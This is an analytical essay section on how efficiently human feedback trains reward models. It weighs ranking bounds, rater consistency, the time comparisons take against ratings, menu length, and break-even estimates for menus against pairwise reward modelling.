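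Two theorems from 2023 cover longer lists in RLHF, but both assume that the person ranks the whole list. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. After $n$ rankings of $K$ answers each, the error in the estimated weights is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

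$$C\sqrt{\frac{K^4\,(d + \log(1/\delta))}{\gamma^2 n}}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\gamma$ depends on how large the rewards can be. This is the simplest form of the bound, and it measures errors only in directions that the data cover. Taken literally, it would require 16 times as many rankings of four answers as of two, which makes longer lists look worse.

Zhu and colleagues think the factor of $K^4$ probably comes from a loose proof. Splitting each ranking into pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did, gives a similar bound without that factor. But with enough data, fitting whole rankings gives more precise estimates than splitting them. The theorems therefore show that learning from rankings works, but not how much human effort a longer list saves.

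Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, do prove a saving. Their algorithm asks for a comparison only when the reward functions that still fit the data disagree about a piece of behaviour. It then repeats the comparison $m$ times to average out mistakes. With rankings of $K$ items, the number of questions is at most of the order

$$\frac{d_R^2}{\alpha^2 g^2 \min(K, m)}$$

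ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $d_R$ measures how complex the reward could be, $\alpha$ how strongly people's choices respond to it, and $g$ how much error in the reward the learning algorithm tolerates. Up to $K = m$, a list of $K$ items therefore cuts the number of questions by a factor of about $K$.

The saving in feedback relies on a peculiarity of the Plackett–Luce model, which treats comparisons between separate pairs within one ranking as independent. Ranking a list with four copies of A and four of B would then give four independent comparisons of A with B, while picking one item from it would show only whether the person chose A or B. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this benefit may be an artifact of the model, since a real person is unlikely to rank identical copies independently.

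The theorem also measures feedback by the number of questions, not the time needed to answer them. If the list held eight different outputs, ranking them would take 195 seconds on the assumptions above. That is 49 seconds for each of the four separate comparisons, slightly longer than asking about the pairs one at a time. The ranking would also contain other information, which isn't used in this theorem. In all menu models of this kind, near-duplicate options can also distort what a system learns from picks.

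### How consistently people answer

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons in 2022. People can disagree because their tastes differ, so it also helps to ask the same person twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked users to compare two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time.

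People who had originally called one answer "much better" chose it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". With only 75 comparisons, the overall disagreement rate of 32% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance. The 32% also includes switches to "about the same", so outright reversals were rarer.

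We can use this figure to estimate how much noise there is in one answer. Suppose each person has a stable preference and each answer matches it with probability $p$, independently of the other. The two answers then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which equals 68% when $p$ is 80%. An answer that is wrong a fifth of the time carries at most 0.28 bits instead of 1. At 45 seconds per comparison, that is 0.37 bits a minute, far below the 1.33 in the table.

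A menu's efficiency then depends mostly on how accurately people choose from it. If they still pick their favourite of three options 80% of the time and split their mistakes evenly, they give 0.61 bits of information a minute. But a longer menu gives people more ways to go wrong. If they prefer the favourite to each of the others as strongly as in the pair, the Plackett–Luce formula predicts that they will pick it only 67% of the time. That would yield 0.31 bits a minute, less than with pairs. The menu of three is more efficient than pairs only if accuracy stays above about 70%.

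Inconsistent answers also mean that researchers must collect more judgements to get enough usable labels. The researchers kept 821 judgements after removing poor-quality ones, but used only the 291 strong preferences, about a third, to train and test their reward model. The model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences correctly. By the same arithmetic as before, 73.9% repeat agreement implies that even a perfect model of people's stable preferences would be right only about 85% of the time.

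Expert judgements can be inconsistent too. For *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers assessed AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting arguments or reviewing a contract. The researchers had instructed the AI to write at three levels of quality. A lawyer's preference matched that of most of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time. The lawyers generally saw different samples of each quality level, so differences between the samples may explain some of the disagreement.

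Agreement can also reflect a shared bias. The better work in this study tended to be longer, so lawyers judged another 300 pairs in which the researchers had reversed which answer was longer. Yang and colleagues estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for better work in the original pairs was associated with length. The estimate assumes that being longer helps an excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it. This may not all be bias, since lawyers may have good reason to prefer a more thorough answer.

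### Are comparisons quicker than ratings?

The lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes to score one answer against a detailed list of criteria. Comparisons also matched the intended order of quality more often. The better answer won 66.9% of comparisons, but it received the higher score in only 54.2% of cases, with ties counting as half.

This is strong evidence against long scoring sheets for this kind of work, but it doesn't test a quick rating from 1 to 10. The lawyers also compared three answers in all three possible pairs, so they had already read both answers by the third comparison, which probably saved time. Based on the researchers' estimates of what lawyers' time is worth, the median comparison costs about $4 at $125 an hour or $32 at $1,000 an hour.

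In a small study by Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026), *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, five people took 10.71 seconds per item to compare paintings and 27.28 to give them simple ratings. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, report that eight people judging image captions were also faster on average with comparisons and agreed with one another more.

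*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), by contrast, notes that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give than comparisons, and proposes a method that combines the two.

The conflict is partly about what to count. Eight paintings need eight ratings, but sorting them by comparisons alone can take at least 16 comparisons. If an item in the painting study means one comparison, 16 comparisons take about 171 seconds and eight ratings take about 218, so comparing saves about 21% of the time rather than about 60%.

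The time a comparison takes depends at least as much on the material as on the type of question. In *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026), ten volunteers spent an average of 148 seconds on each pair of charts, including the time to rate each chart first, so the 24 pairs took about an hour. An estimate of 45 seconds per comparison is therefore reasonable for short texts but far too low for legal work.

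### Menu length, order and fatigue

The best evidence on list length comes from an experiment with 360 people, reported in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026). Each person guided an AI system that either summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of photographs. Different groups rated one result at a time, compared two, or rated or ranked a longer list. The paper dates from 2022 but was not published until October 2026.

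People took longer over each list than over each pair. In the summarising task, the time per item did not differ significantly between pairs and ranked lists, which fits the assumption that reading time grows in proportion to the number of options. People who ranked lists also didn't finish in significantly fewer rounds, so the extra time per list brought no obvious saving. However, they were more satisfied than people who compared pairs, at 74 out of 100 compared with 64.

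People summarising articles also chose "I don't know" more often when they had to rank every item without ties than when ties were allowed. The experiment didn't include a menu from which people pick one item, so it isn't direct evidence of how long such a menu should be.

Very long menus are impractical. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) argues that scanning a large pool for a single winner demands too much of a user. Its method instead shows the user two items at a time from a pool of 20 texts or 40 images, keeping the preferred one and comparing it with another.

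For a short list, comparing options in pairs can take longer than choosing from a menu. With eight options and the reading times above, one menu takes 165 seconds. Seven comparisons take 195 seconds if the person remembers the current favourite, and 315 if they reread it every time.

Comparing options in pairs may be worth the extra time if people don't read the whole menu. Das (2026), in *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once*, gives the example of someone who values coffee at 8, juice at 7 and tea at 6. If she sees all three at once, she may overlook the coffee and choose juice. If she first chooses between coffee and tea, and then between the winner and juice, she ends up with coffee. The argument is theoretical and assumes that people pay full attention to each pair.

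The order of the options could matter for similar reasons, but researchers have tested this less for menus than for AI judges. Shuffling KnowNo's options would reduce any tendency people might have to accept the first one, but it would also hide the ranking that the proof for longer tasks relies on.

Fatigue depends on the number of criteria people judge as well as the number of options. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), 18 people compared pairs of images of public spaces over five two-week batches. Judging six criteria for every pair tired them more and made the task harder, while cutting the number to three improved engagement. A designer who adds questions to each comparison may get more information from the first few answers but worse answers later.

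### When menus take as much time as comparisons

How soon a menu uses up the time it saves depends on how often people see it. As an illustration, suppose that a reward model needs 30,000 comparisons at 45 seconds each, or 375 hours of work. The alternative shows a person a menu of three options in 10% of decisions, and each menu takes 65 seconds. The average is then 6.5 seconds per decision, so the two methods take equal time after

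$$\frac{30{,}000 \times 45}{0.10 \times 65} \approx 208{,}000 \text{ decisions}$$

One user who needs 20 decisions a day would take 28 years to reach that number, while a thousand such users would take just over ten days. A menu therefore suits a system with few users or rare decisions, whereas the effort of training a reward model is spread across all its users.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions.

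| Change to the example | Decisions until the times are equal |
|---|---|
| None | 208,000 |
| The menu appears in 67% of decisions, as in KnowNo's kitchen tasks | 31,000 |
| An AI judge replaces all but 3,000 human comparisons | 21,000 |
| The person would have spent 60 seconds on each menu decision anyway | 2.7 million |

In the last row, the menu adds only five seconds to a decision that the person had to make anyway. If she would have spent more than 65 seconds without it, the menu saves her time from the first use, so there is no break-even point.

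Reward modelling does better in the third row because AI labels cut the human work before deployment by 90% in this example. The menu can then compete only if people rarely have to choose from it or if it replaces decisions they already make. Both cases leave out some human work, including smaller tasks, such as labelling KnowNo's calibration cases, and larger ones, such as collecting new comparisons when developers train the next model. They also assume that both methods lead to equally good decisions.

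### The missing head-to-head test

No published experiment appears to have tested that last assumption by comparing menus with a pairwise reward model on the same task, with the same amount of human time. The closest is *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which compared two ways of collecting data for a reward model. In the standard version, a person chooses between two clips of a simulated robot. In the new one, they see an overview of all the robot's behaviour, with similar clips close together, and choose between two groups of clips.

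With the group version, experts gave 86.7% more preferences than with pairs. In a separate simulation study of six robot tasks, it raised the final reward by 69%. But one choice between groups produces several pairs of clips for training, and these overlap much as InstructGPT's did, so 86.7% more preferences doesn't necessarily mean 86.7% more information. The users could also choose which groups to compare, so the improvement may have come partly from better-chosen comparisons and not only from larger ones.

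Kompatscher and colleagues show that giving people more than two options can help a reward model, but they don't show that menus can replace one. The wildfire game would be a good place to test that. One group of players could choose from menus during the game, while another spent the same number of hours comparing clips to train a reward model. The game's score would show which method saved more forest, and longer runs would show how the result changes as the menus take up more of people's time.
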